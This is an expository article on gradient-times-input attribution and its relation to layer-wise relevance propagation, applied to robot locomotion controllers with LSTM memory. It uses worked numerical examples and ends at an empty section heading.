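# Gradient-times-input attribution in neural network controllers: tracing an action back to the hidden units that drive it

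## The controller, its hidden units and the question asked of them

Gradient-times-input attribution is a method for explaining a single output of a neural network. It gives each input and internal signal a signed score, which is the signal's current value times the rate at which the output would change if the signal changed slightly. In a network that controls a robot, the output is an action, such as the torque at one hip joint, and researchers use the scores to trace the action back to the sensor readings and internal units that contributed to it. The reliability of the scores depends a good deal on the network, especially on whether it has a memory.

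The method belongs to explainable reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by whether they aim to explain an agent's overall behaviour, a stretch of its interaction with the environment, or one action in a given situation. Gradient-times-input explains single actions. It does not directly explain why training produced a controller that acts this way.

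### One time step of a walking robot

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives an observation of its situation, takes an action, arrives in a new situation and collects a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, or controller, to increase the reward the agent collects over time. The controller is the network that maps observations, and its own memory if it has one, to an action at each time step.

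Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026), in *Towards Torque-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Locomotion*, trained such a controller in simulation for the Unitree B1, a heavy four-legged robot. Its observation at each step is a list of 65 numbers covering the body's acceleration, rotation and orientation; the user's commanded velocity; the angle and speed of each of the 12 joints; the previous step's torques and network output; and whether each foot touches the ground. The network turns this list into 12 numbers, one per joint. Software multiplies them by 30, clips them to the motors' limits and sends them out as torques. The body moves, the sensors take new readings, and the calculation starts again. Engineers call this a closed loop because each action helps determine the next observation.

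The reward in that study is a weighted sum of terms for matching the commanded velocity, keeping a regular gait and staying upright, with penalties for faults such as slipping feet, a tilted body and jerky commands. No term specifies which leg should move, or how far, when something pushes the robot sideways. The simulation pushed it every 10 to 15 seconds, and after 20,000 training iterations the controller could recover. No programmer wrote this response, so it is encoded somewhere in the network's learned parameters.

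Many walking controllers output target joint positions instead of torques. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz note that joint positions are the traditional choice. The humanoid policy in *Robust Humanoid Walking on Compliant and Uneven Terrain with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) outputs 12 target angles for the leg joints 40 times a second, and a fixed formula converts them to torques 1,000 times a second. The formula adds a term proportional to the gap between target angle and actual angle to a term that damps the joint's motion. An attribution method applied to such a network explains the target angle, but the torque also depends on the joint's current position. Torque controllers are therefore simpler to reason about.

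### Units, weights and gradients

A unit in a neural network multiplies each incoming signal by a number called a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed curve called the activation function. The result is the unit's activation. A hidden unit, which some researchers call a neuron, lies between the observation and the action. Training sets the weights and biases, which the network then uses to compute new activations at every time step.

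Suppose a unit receives a roll rate of 0.5 with weight 2 and a sideways velocity of −1 with weight 0.5, and has a bias of 0.1. The sum is z = 1 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. The unit's output depends on its activation function, and three activation functions matter here.

| Activation function | Formula | Range of outputs | Output at z = 0.6 | Slope at z = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU (rectified linear unit) | z if z is positive, otherwise 0 | 0 upwards | 0.60 | 1 |
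| tanh (hyperbolic tangent) | (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ) / (eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ) | −1 to 1 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Sigmoid, written σ | 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) | 0 to 1 | 0.65 | 0.23 |

The gradient of an output with respect to a signal is the change in the output per unit of change in the signal, for a very small change and with the other signals in the same layer held fixed. In the example, the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the roll rate is the weight times the slope, which is 2 with ReLU and about 0.46 with the sigmoid. In a network with many layers, the gradient is found by multiplying the weights and slopes along each path from the signal to the output, then adding the products.

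### Memory

A single observation often leaves out something the controller needs, such as how slippery the ground has been over the last few steps. *Remember Where You Walk* (2026) describes two common remedies for this partial observability. The policy can receive a fixed-length history of observations, or it can have a recurrent state, which is a set of internal numbers that the network carries from one time step to the next. The Unitree controller has no recurrent state, but the controller in *Neural dynamics of robust legged robots* (Rush, Heckman and colleagues, 2024) has a recurrent layer of 128 long short-term memory (LSTM) cells just before the layer that outputs the torques.

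An LSTM carries two lists of numbers forward in time, the cell state c and the hidden state h. At time step t it takes in the signals x from the layer below and both lists from the step before. The documentation page for PyTorch's *LSTM*, part of a standard software library for neural networks, gives the calculation in six lines. With each line's two biases merged into one, they are:

$$
\begin{aligned}
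i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i) \\
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f) \\
g_t &= \tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_{t-1} + b_g) \\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o) \\
c_t &= c_{t-1} \odot f_t + g_t \odot i_t \\
h_t &= \tanh(c_t) \odot o_t
\end{aligned}
$$

W and U stand for tables of weights, b for biases, and ⊙ for multiplication element by element.

The lines for i, f and o compute the three gates. A gate is a unit with a value between 0 and 1 that multiplies another signal. Each gate here is the sigmoid of a weighted sum of the current input and the previous hidden state. The line for g computes candidate content for the memory. PyTorch's page also lists g as a gate, but g is the output of a tanh, ranges from −1 to 1, and is multiplied by a gate.

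The fifth line updates the memory by multiplying the old cell state by the forget gate f, multiplying the candidate by the input gate i, and adding the results. The last line produces the hidden state by applying tanh to the cell state and multiplying the result by the output gate o. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) says the output gate determines whether the memory cell should influence the output at the current step. With an old cell state of 2, gates f = 0.9, i = 0.5 and o = 0.8, and a candidate of −0.4, the new cell state is 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6 and the new hidden state is 0.8 × tanh(1.6), or about 0.74. A cell can therefore hold a large value that has little effect on the action while the output gate is nearly closed, but influences it several steps later when the gate opens.

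The values of h and c that enter the LSTM layer from the previous step are the pre-LSTM units, and the values of h that leave it towards the action are the post-LSTM units. Hidden unit 13 therefore appears on both sides of the layer. Its incoming value affects the torque only through the gates and the candidate, while its outgoing value feeds the output layer directly, so its score for the same torque can be quite different in the two places.

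### Sensitivity, contribution and ablation

"How important is this unit for the torque?" can mean at least three things. Sensitivity, which the gradient measures, is how much the torque would change if the unit's activation changed a little. Contribution is how much of the torque's present value we credit to the unit. The ablation effect is what changes when an experimenter replaces the unit's activation with a fixed value, called the reference value.

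A simple example is a controller with one hidden unit h, which averages 1 during normal walking, and an action a = 2h. The ablation effect in the table is the original action minus the action with the unit held fixed.

| | h = 0 | h = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Action a | 0 | 6 |
| Sensitivity (gradient) | 2 | 2 |
| Contribution (gradient times activation) | 0 | 6 |
| Ablation effect, unit held at 0 | 0 | 6 |
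| Ablation effect, unit held at its average of 1 | −2 | 4 |

The gradient is the same in both columns because a straight line has a constant slope. At h = 3 the unit contributes the whole torque of 6, but holding it at its average would lower the torque by only 4, because it would still supply 2. At h = 0 the unit contributes nothing, yet holding it at its average would raise the torque from 0 to 2. If a unit that normally restrains the hip dropped to zero during a stumble, its contribution at that moment would therefore be zero, even though the loss of its usual restraint affected the torque.

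Contribution and ablation to zero agree in both columns, as they must in a linear model. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that gradient-times-input in such a model equals the effect of setting the input to zero, as do the other attribution methods they examined. In this example, contribution and ablation can therefore differ only when the reference value is not zero. In a network with curved activation functions and gates, they can differ even when it is zero.

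Zero is an obvious reference value for a dark pixel in an image, but an odd one for a hidden unit that hovers around 0.8 throughout the gait cycle, because it puts the network in a state that may never occur during walking. Rush and colleagues held their ablated units at their average over the walking cycle for this or a similar reason. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the general trade-off: small changes have well-understood properties and need no reference value, while switching a feature off is more natural to ask about but requires much more computing and a reference value that is hard to choose.

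With two signals, the measures can rank them differently. Ancona and colleagues imagine a model in which capital after ten years is 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. Someone who put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second ends up with 115,000. The second investment has the larger gradient, 10 against 1.05, so it is the better place for the next dollar. But the first investment contributed 105,000 dollars of the total and the second only 10,000.

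*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) gives a nonlinear example, the function sin(x₁) + cos(x₂) with both inputs at zero. The output is 1. Its slope is 1 with respect to x₁ and 0 with respect to x₂, but all of its value comes from the cosine term, so the paper credits x₂. Gradient-times-input would credit neither input, because multiplying each slope by an input of zero gives zero. The method measures contributions relative to a reference where all inputs are zero, and here the inputs are already at that reference, so there is no change in output to attribute. "Contribution" is less precisely defined than the gradient, and a formula for it depends on the choice of reference point.

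These differences also show up in trained networks. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, the standard three-equation example of chaos. Across 500 states of the system, gradient scores and scores of the gradient-times-input type were almost uncorrelated, with coefficients between −0.08 and 0.02. Ignoring the signs raised the correlation to 0.35 at most. The middle of the system's butterfly-shaped path shows why. Gradients peak there because a small change can send the forecast to the other wing, but two of the variables are close to zero, so multiplying by their values gives them very small gradient-times-input scores. The network had only three inputs and no memory, so the coefficients will not carry over to a robot, but they show that the two kinds of score can't be treated as rough substitutes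 for each other.

### Scores for units without names

Sensors are labelled, so if the roll rate gets a high score for the hip torque during a stumble, an engineer knows what that means and can check it by blanking out the roll rate. In a controller with memory, earlier readings also affect the action, but only through the recurrent state. Scores that cover only the current sensor readings leave out this effect.

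As Rush and colleagues point out, the recurrent units' initial weights are random, so the design doesn't show which of them, if any, drive a recovery from a push. Ablating each of the 128 units in turn is feasible but may be uninformative, because several units can drive a behaviour together and compensate for one another when one is removed. Testing combinations quickly becomes impractical, because 128 units form about 10.7 million sets of four and 1.4 trillion sets of eight, and each test needs a batch of simulated pushes to estimate how often the robot stays up.

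Gradient-times-input is a cheap way to get a shortlist. For hidden unit j and a chosen action a, the contribution score is

$$
s_j = h_j \cdot \frac{\partial a}{\partial h_j},
$$

the unit's activation times the gradient of the action with respect to it. One run forward through the network and one backward give the scores of all units for one torque; 12 torques take 12 backward runs. Rush and colleagues took the procedure from the literature on layer-wise relevance propagation, a related family of methods with which it coincides only under certain conditions. The score is in the units of the action, so scores for the same torque are comparable across units whose activations have quite different ranges. The sign needs some care with joints, where plus and minus are directions of rotation: when the torque is −5, a unit with a score of −3 is helping to produce it, and one with a score of +3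 is working against it.

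## How gradient-times-input is computed and when it equals layer-wise relevance propagation

Gradient-times-input scores how much each unit in a layer contributes to one output of a trained network at one moment, such as the torque a at the left hip. A forward pass on that moment's observation gives the layer's activations. A backward pass from a, as in training but without changing the weights, gives the derivative of a with respect to every unit. Each unit's contribution score is its activation multiplied by its derivative.

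In a controller with memory, the hidden state and cell state from the previous step are inputs to the current step, so they need scores too. The scores at each layer account for the same action, so adding the sensors' scores to the hidden units' scores would count it twice.

### Which number to explain

For a torque controller, the number to explain is the network's output before clipping. On the Unitree robot, software scales and clips this output before it reaches the motors. Explaining the scaled torque instead of the raw output multiplies every score by 30 and leaves the ranking unchanged. Explaining the clipped torque can reduce every score to zero, because when a motor is at its limit, a small change in the network doesn't change the torque. This is most likely to happen during the violent corrections that a researcher wants to understand.

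Some controllers choose from a short list of actions instead, such as the buttons of a video game. They usually compute one number per action, called a logit, and turn the logits z into probabilities with the softmax function, p_a = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b). Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*, allow either a logit or a probability as the output to explain. The scores are not the same, though. If s_j(y) is the score of unit j for output y, differentiating the logarithm of the softmax gives

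$$
s_j(\log p_a) = s_j(z_a) - \sum_b p_b \, s_j(z_b).
$$

A unit's score for an action's log-probability is its score for that action's logit minus its probability-weighted average score over all the logits. Multiplying this by p_a gives the unit's score for the probability itself.

Take a controller with two actions, "left" and "right", and two hidden units. Unit A has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 to both logits. Unit B has an activation of 1, with a weight of 1 to "left" and −1 to "right". The logits are then 4 and 2, and the probability of "left" is 0.88.

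| Output to explain | Score of unit A | Score of unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of "left" | 3 | 1 |
| Logit of "left" minus logit of "right" | 0 | 2 |
| Log-probability of "left" | 0 | 0.24 |
| Probability of "left" | 0 | 0.21 |

Unit A contributes the most to the logit but doesn't affect the choice, because it raises both logits equally. Using the log-probability instead fixes this error, but it can make a unit look less important as its activation grows. If unit B's activation triples to 3, the probability of "left" rises to 0.998, while the unit's score for the log-probability drops from 0.24 to 0.015. The score drops because the softmax is nearly saturated, so small changes in the activation barely change the log-probability.

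Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, recommend scoring the logits for this reason and subtracting each unit's mean score over all classes so that a unit like A drops out. Another solution is to explain the difference between two logits. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) do this for the singular and plural forms of a verb in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*. The difference suits a controller well when there is an obvious alternative action, because explaining it shows why the agent went left rather than right.

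Log-probabilities cause even more trouble with torques. Many controllers that output continuous actions compute a mean torque μ and, during training, add random noise with standard deviation σ. The score for the log-probability of the applied torque a is then (a − μ)/σ² times the score for μ. If the robot applies the mean torque, as is common after training, every score is zero. If noise is added, the signs of all the scores depend on whether the noise raised or lowered the torque. Computing scores for the mean torque instead avoids both problems.

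### The relevance rule

Rush and colleagues took their procedure from the literature on layer-wise relevance propagation, which originally used no derivatives. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) proposed the method in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* to show which pixels of an image led a classifier to its decision. The method works backward from the output's value. Each unit receives a share of that value, called its relevance R, and divides it among the units that feed into it, in proportion to what each supplied.

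Let j be a unit in the lower layer with activation x_j, k a unit in the layer above, and w_jk the weight between them. The sum that enters unit k is z_k = Σ_j x_j w_jk + b_k, where b_k is the bias. The epsilon rule gives unit j the relevance

$$
R_j = \sum_k \frac{x_j w_{jk}}{z_k + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(z_k)} \, R_k .
$$

The fraction is the part of z_k that came from unit j. The small positive number ε keeps the denominator away from zero, where the fraction could grow without limit. It also absorbs some relevance at every layer. According to *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019), it absorbs the most where the incoming signals are weak or contradictory, so a large ε leaves only the most prominent contributions.

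Bach and colleagues wanted relevance to be conserved, meaning that the relevances in each layer add up to the output, but they warned that conservation does not determine the scores. For example, one formula they give conserves relevance but assigns every input a score with the same sign as the output, so no input can count as evidence against the decision. Relevance propagation is therefore a family of rules, and "we used LRP" does not specify which rule a study applied. In the same paper, they offer a second rule that handles positive and negative contributions separately.

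They also distinguished the method from derivatives, since it works even for activation functions that have no derivative at some points. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) and *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* (Kindermans, Müller and colleagues, 2016) showed that the basic rule and gradient-times-input give identical scores in ReLU networks. Ancona and colleagues later derived this result from a more general one. Arras and colleagues credit gradient-times-input to a 2015 paper by Denil and colleagues and to *Not Just A Black Box*.

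### Why the two agree in a ReLU network

When ε is zero, R_j = x_j · ∂a/∂x_j in every layer. The proof works backward from the action, one layer at a time.

The action is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations plus a bias, a = Σ_k x_k v_k + c, and its relevance is its own value, a. The rule gives unit k the fraction x_k v_k / a of that relevance, which is x_k v_k. Since v_k is the derivative of a with respect to x_k, this equals the unit's gradient-times-input.

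Now suppose that it holds for some layer, so that R_k = x_k · ∂a/∂x_k. For a unit j one layer further down, the rule gives

$$
R_j = \sum_k \frac{x_j w_{jk}}{z_k}\, x_k \frac{\partial a}{\partial x_k}
    = x_j \sum_k w_{jk}\, \frac{x_k}{z_k}\, \frac{\partial a}{\partial x_k}.
$$

The chain rule for the ordinary gradient has the same form as this expression, but with the slope of the activation function, f′(z_k), in place of x_k/z_k, the unit's output divided by its input. For a ReLU unit, the ratio and the slope are both 1 when the input is positive, because the output equals the input, and both 0 when the input is negative, because the output is 0. The two expressions are therefore equal, so the claim also holds for the lower layer and, by repeating the argument, for every layer down to the sensors.

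If z_k is zero, the fraction is undefined, even though the unit's output is zero and there is nothing to pass on. Shrikumar and colleagues and Arras and colleagues both point out that gradient-times-input needs no ε because it involves no division.

A small controller shows the agreement in numbers. It has two sensor readings, x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, and two hidden units:

$$
\begin{aligned}
h_1 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) = 2 \\
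h_2 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5x_1 + x_2) = 2.5 \\
a &= 1.5h_1 - 0.4h_2 = 3 - 1 = 2
\end{aligned}
$$

Using the gradient, the derivatives of a with respect to h₁ and h₂ are 1.5 and −0.4, so the hidden scores are 1.5 × 2 = 3 and −0.4 × 2.5 = −1. The derivative for each sensor is the sum over its paths through the hidden units, which is 1.5 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.3 for x₁ and 1.5 × (−1) − 0.4 × 1 = −1.9 for x₂. Multiplying these derivatives by the sensor readings gives scores of 3.9 and −1.9.

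Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the action's relevance of 2 into 3 for h₁ and −1 for h₂. The input to h₁ is 2, with 3 coming from x₁ and −1 from x₂, so x₁ receives 3/2 of h₁'s relevance and x₂ receives −1/2 of it.

| Relevance passed back | To x₁ | To x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From h₁, which holds 3 | 4.5 | −1.5 | 3 |
| From h₂, which holds −1 | −0.6 | −0.4 | −1 |
| Sum | 3.9 | −1.9 | 2 |

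The scores match, and the scores in each layer sum to the action. Raising ε to 0.1, the value Higgs and colleagues used in their Lorenz study, changes the sensor scores to 3.53 and −1.73. These total 1.81, with the other 0.19 absorbed by ε. Changing the rule makes a much bigger difference. If each unit passes relevance only to the signals that contributed positively, as Bach and colleagues' second rule permits, x₁ receives 2 and x₂ receives 0. The total is still correct, but the scores no longer show that x₂ reduced the action.

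### Where the agreement ends

The proof used ReLU only to replace the ratio f(z)/z with the slope f′(z). Ancona and colleagues generalized this by describing the epsilon rule, when ε is negligible, as gradient-times-input with the slope of every activation function replaced by the ratio of its output to its input. The two methods agree on a network whenever the ratio equals the slope at every unit. This happens when the activation function consists of straight pieces that would pass through the origin if extended, as in ReLU and the variants that pass on a small fraction of a negative input.

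*Not Just A Black Box* gives a looser condition, that all activation functions be piecewise linear. Its proof covers ReLU, but the condition as worded also allows a function that rises with its input until z = 1 and stays flat at 1 from there. At z = 2 that function has an output-to-input ratio of 0.5 and a slope of 0, so the two methods give different attributions.

The activation functions inside an LSTM fail the test too:

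| Activation function | Output/input at z = 0.6 | Slope at z = 0.6 | Output/input at z = 0.01 | Slope at z = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| tanh | 0.90 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sigmoid | 1.08 | 0.23 | 50.25 | 0.25 |

With tanh, the two methods differ little when the input is near zero, and the difference grows as the input moves away from zero. The disagreement is worse with the sigmoid because it outputs 0.5 when its input is zero, so the ratio of output to input grows without bound as the input approaches zero. Ancona and colleagues found that the epsilon rule failed to produce meaningful scores for image classifiers with sigmoid units, and that the scores were concentrated on a few pixels. They suspected that this ratio was the cause.

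Multiplying one signal by another also breaks both the agreement and conservation. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, imagine a network that recognises a study room by computing 3 × book + 2 × desk × lamp × book, where each variable is 1 if the object is present. With all three present, the output is 5. Gradient-times-input assigns 5 to the book, 2 to the desk and 2 to the lamp, which makes 9, because each of the three factors is credited with the whole product. Deng and colleagues say the method leaves such interactions out entirely. Their description fits a gradient evaluated at the reference point, where all objects are absent, but the method as defined here evaluates the gradient at the current input, so it counts the interaction three times.

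An LSTM has both problems, because its gates are sigmoids and they multiply other signals, so relevance propagation needs separate rules for them. The two methods still agree on the post-LSTM units if the layer between those units and the torque is linear. Only the first step of the proof applies to them, and that step doesn't depend on ReLU. Both methods score each unit as its activation times its output weight, however complicated the LSTM is. This agreement isn't guaranteed for the pre-LSTM units, because their scores have to be propagated back through the LSTM.

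Arras and colleagues describe how to make the two methods agree by having the software treat the ratio f(z)/z as a constant during the backward pass. This changes the gradient but not the network's output, and the modified gradient times the activation is exactly the relevance score. They proved this for each rule that relevance propagation needs in a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. For one recent variant of the rules, their version ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as an existing toolbox that computes relevance explicitly.

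The modification matters a good deal in practice. Arras and colleagues tested the methods on about 29,000 sentences in which a language model has to choose the singular or plural form of a verb, and checked whether the grammatical subject was among the two highest-scoring words or word pieces. In GPT-2 small, relevance propagation succeeded in 74% of cases, plain gradient-times-input in 26%, and random scores in 28%. The test assumes that the model relies on the subject when it gets the verb right, which is plausible but unproven for any single sentence. Still, the gap is too large to treat the two methods as interchangeable in networks that violate the conditions, and a good result for relevance propagation in such a network is not evidence that gradient-times-input works there.

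### What biases do to the total

The worked example had no biases. If h₁ has a bias of −1, then h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 1) = 1, and the action falls to 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. The hidden scores become 1.5 and −1, which still add up to the action. But the sensor scores stay at 3.9 and −1.9, because neither the readings nor the slopes have changed, and they add up to 2, which is four times the action.

The missing −1.5 belongs to the bias, which is the bias of −1 times the derivative of 1.5 along its path. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* treats a bias as an extra unit with a constant activation of 1, whose share of relevance gets stuck there because nothing feeds it. Bach and colleagues expressed the loss as a formula. With ε at zero, the relevance that unit k passes down to its real inputs is

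$$
\sum_j R_{j \leftarrow k} = R_k \left(1 - \frac{b_k}{z_k}\right).
$$

For h₁ this gives 1.5 × (1 + 1) = 3, twice what the unit received. So if the network has biases, conservation holds only when the total includes their shares, and a mismatch without them is no sign of a programming error. To check the software, Arras and colleagues suggest setting all biases to zero, since the scores should then add up to the output exactly.

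The sensor scores can be made to add up to 0.5 in more than one way, but the scores differ depending on the method. Leaving the bias out of the denominator gives 1.65 and −1.15. Splitting the bias's −1.5 evenly between the two sensors, which is one way to carry out a suggestion by Bach and colleagues, gives 3.15 and −2.65. Neither pair equals gradient-times-input, and nothing in the network provides a reason to prefer one pair over the other.

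Biases can also make the scores jump. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje consider a unit that computes ReLU(x − 10). As x rises from 9.9 to 10.1, the output rises only from 0 to 0.1, but the input's score jumps from 0 to 10.1 and the bias's score drops from 0 to −10. In a controller with a unit that responds only beyond a certain tilt, the tilt sensor could likewise jump to the top of the ranking as the robot crosses that threshold, even though the torque hardly changes.

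### The reference value of zero

The score h_j · ∂a/∂h_j estimates how much the action a would fall if hidden unit j were ablated, meaning its activation h_j were set to zero. The estimate is linear because it assumes the action keeps changing at its present rate as h_j falls. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje stress that this makes zero the baseline by default, and they advise asking what one wants to measure differences against.

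For any other reference value r_j, the corrected score is

$$
s_j^{\,r} = (h_j - r_j)\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial h_j}.
$$

Return to the example without biases and suppose that h₁ and h₂ average 1.8 and 0.5 during normal walking.

| | h₁ | h₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Activation now | 2 | 2.5 |
| Average during normal walking | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Gradient of the action | 1.5 | −0.4 |
| Score, reference value zero | 3 | −1 |
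| Score, reference value average | 0.3 | −0.8 |
| Change in the action if held at the average | −0.3 | +0.8 |

The usual score ranks h₁ first by a factor of three. But h₁ is already close to its average, and setting it to that average would lower the action by only 0.3. Unit h₂ is far from its average, and setting it to that average would raise the action by 0.8. A researcher who ablated the top unit in the uncorrected ranking to its average would find a small effect and might blame the method, although the mismatch arises because the scores and the ablation use different reference values. The corrected scores predict the ablation exactly here because the action is linear in the hidden units. They add up to −0.5, the difference between the present action of 2 and the 2.5 that the average activations would produce.

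A walking robot's hidden units rise and fall with every stride, so their scores depend on which average is subtracted. Suppose h₁ averages 1.8 over the whole stride but 2.4 at the point in the stride where the push arrives. Its score is 0.3 with the whole-stride average, but 1.5 × (2 − 2.4) = −0.6 with the average for that point. The average for that point is better for explaining how the controller reacted to the push, because a score based on the whole-stride average mixes the reaction with the ordinary rhythm of walking.

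Sensors have the same problem, and their zero is more arbitrary because it is often set by convention. Suppose the torque has a gradient of 2 with respect to a knee angle. The same angle might read 1.6 radians when measured from a straight leg, for a score of 3.2, and 0.1 radians when measured from the standing pose, for a score of 0.2. Changing one bias compensates for the shift, so the two controllers produce identical torques in every situation. Nielsen and colleagues list insensitivity to such shifts among the requirements for an attribution method. Gradient-times-input does not meet this requirement. The corrected score does, because the reading and the reference value shift by the same amount, which cancels.

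Kindermans and colleagues showed a related weakness using a handwritten-digit classifier with one hidden layer of 200 ReLU units. On images without noise, gradient-times-input gave crisp pictures of the digit, partly because the background pixels were exactly zero and so had to score zero. As the researchers added more random noise, these pictures got worse, while maps of the gradient alone stayed fairly stable. They judged the maps by eye and called the evaluation preliminary, but the mechanism applies to any signal that fluctuates around a value other than zero, as most hidden units of a walking controller probably do.

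In a curved network the corrected score is also an estimate, because the slope changes between the present activation and the reference value. The size of the error depends on the network. Ancona and colleagues compared the scores from several methods with the measured effect of setting inputs to zero. In a small tanh network for handwritten digits, gradient-times-input matched the effect of removing single pixels more closely than the other gradient-based methods did. In Inception V3, a large image classifier, all the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting even the direction of the change.

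### The same product in network pruning

Researchers multiplied activations by gradients long before anyone tried to explain a robot's actions this way. Michael Mozer and Paul Smolensky used the product on hidden units in their 1989 paper *Skeletonization*, to decide which units to remove from a trained network. They defined the relevance of a unit as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. Measuring this directly takes a separate pass through the training examples for every unit. To avoid the expense, they multiplied each unit's output by a coefficient α, which is 1 for a normal unit and 0 for a removed one, and estimated the effect of removal from the slope at α = 1. For an error E, the chain rule gives

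$$
\left.\frac{\partial E}{\partial \alpha_j}\right|_{\alpha_j = 1} = h_j \,\frac{\partial E}{\partial h_j},
$$

which is gradient-times-input with the error in place of the action. Mozer and Smolensky's relevance is this number with its sign reversed.

In a controller, reducing a unit's output by 1% lowers the action by about 1% of the unit's score. In the worked example, h₁ has a score of 3, so reducing h₁ from 2 to 1.98 lowers the action by 0.03. The risk is in extrapolating from a 1% reduction to a 100% reduction, which pruning and attribution both do. Attribution patching, a later application of the same shortcut to language models, does this too.

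Zero is a sensible reference value for pruning, since a deleted unit sends nothing to the next layer. The other difference is that Mozer and Smolensky averaged the score over many examples, because they wanted to find units that were dispensable in general. An average over hours of steady walking could give a very low rank to a unit that hardly affects the torque until something pushes the robot, even if the robot cannot recover from the push without it.

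## Errors inside one time step: saturated units and gates

In an LSTM, it is risky to estimate the effect of removing a signal from the effect of changing it by 1%, because the tanh and sigmoid functions flatten out at large inputs and the gates multiply other signals. Both problems appear in the equation for the hidden state, h = o · tanh(c), where o is the output gate and c is the cell state.

### A saturated cell state

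A cell with o = 0.9 and c = 3 has a hidden state h = o tanh(c) of 0.896, since tanh(3) is 0.995. The slope of tanh at 3 is only 0.0099, so the gradient of h with respect to c is 0.9 × 0.0099, or about 0.0089. Multiplying by c gives a score of 0.027. This is 3% of the hidden state, although setting c to zero would reduce the hidden state to zero.

The cell is saturated at c = 3, where the tanh curve is so flat that small changes in c hardly affect the output. Layer-wise relevance propagation avoids this problem by not using the slope. In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) pass relevance unchanged from the output of an activation function to its input. If the gate receives no relevance, the cell state receives the full 0.896. This is equivalent to replacing the slope of 0.0099 with the output-to-input ratio tanh(3)/3 = 0.332, since 0.9 × 0.332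 × 3 = 0.896. *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (2020) gets the same result by treating the output gate as part of the activation function, so that o · tanh is a single function applied to c.

The size of the error depends on how far the cell is into the flat part of the curve.

| Cell state c | Hidden state h, with o = 0.9 | Gradient-times-input score of c | Score as a share of h |
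|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.416 | 0.354 | 85% |
| 1 | 0.685 | 0.378 | 55% |
| 2 | 0.868 | 0.127 | 15% |
| 3 | 0.896 | 0.027 | 3% |
| 5 | 0.900 | 0.001 | 0.1% |

The score peaks when c is about 0.77 and then falls, while the hidden state keeps rising. A cell with c = 0.5 scores 13 times as high as a cell with c = 3 but produces less than half as much output. Ranking by score can therefore put the cells with the largest stored values last, which may partly explain why cell units scored low in Rush and colleagues' quadruped.

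A low score is sometimes correct, though. If the cell averages 2.5 during normal walking, holding it there would lower h by only 0.008, and the score corrected for that reference value is 0.004. But if the cell averages 0.5 and a push has just driven it to 3, holding it at its average would lower h by 0.48, while the corrected score is only 0.022. The gradient at c = 3 is the same in both cases, so it can't show whether the cell was already saturated or has just reacted to the push.

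### Why products count twice

For a product f = gs of a gate g and a signal s, the derivative with respect to g is s, so the gate's score is gs. The signal's score is also gs, so the total is 2gs, twice the output. In the one-cell example, gradient-times-input gives the gate a score of 0.9 × 0.995 = 0.896, equal to the entire hidden state, and gives the cell 3% of that. Relevance propagation, if it ignores gates, assigns the entire hidden state to the cell and nothing to the gate.

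Both scores for gs correctly predict the effect of ablation, because setting either factor to zero removes the whole product, but it is a mistake to read them as shares of the output.

Euler's theorem for homogeneous functions explains the doubling. A function is homogeneous of degree k if multiplying all its inputs by a positive number λ multiplies its output by λᵏ:

$$
f(\lambda x_1, \dots, \lambda x_n) = \lambda^k f(x_1, \dots, x_n).
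$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to λ and then setting λ = 1 gives

$$
\sum_j x_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} = k\, f(x_1, \dots, x_n).
$$

The left-hand side is the sum of the gradient-times-input scores. Linear networks and ReLU networks without biases have degree 1, so their scores add up to the output. A product of two signals has degree 2, so its scores add up to twice the output. The study-room example from Deng and colleagues has a term of degree 1, worth 3, and a term of degree 3, worth 2, so its scores add up to 1 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 9. A constant has degree 0, so a bias in the output layer adds to the action but not to the scores.

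The tanh function has no fixed degree, but the left-hand side still measures the rate at which the output grows when all the signals in a layer grow in proportion. Saturation lowers the total of the scores, and multiplication raises it. For example, tanh is saturated at c = 3, where raising the cell state by 1% raises the hidden state by only 0.03%, so the score is 3% of the output.

Doubling every score would not change the ranking, but products can change it because they scale a signal's score by a factor that depends on how many products the signal passes through. Suppose one signal reaches the action directly, and another passes through three successive blocks that each multiply two linear functions of their input. The first signal's score equals its contribution to the action. The second signal's contribution has degree 2³ = 8, so its score is eight times its contribution.

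### Scoring the gate's input instead

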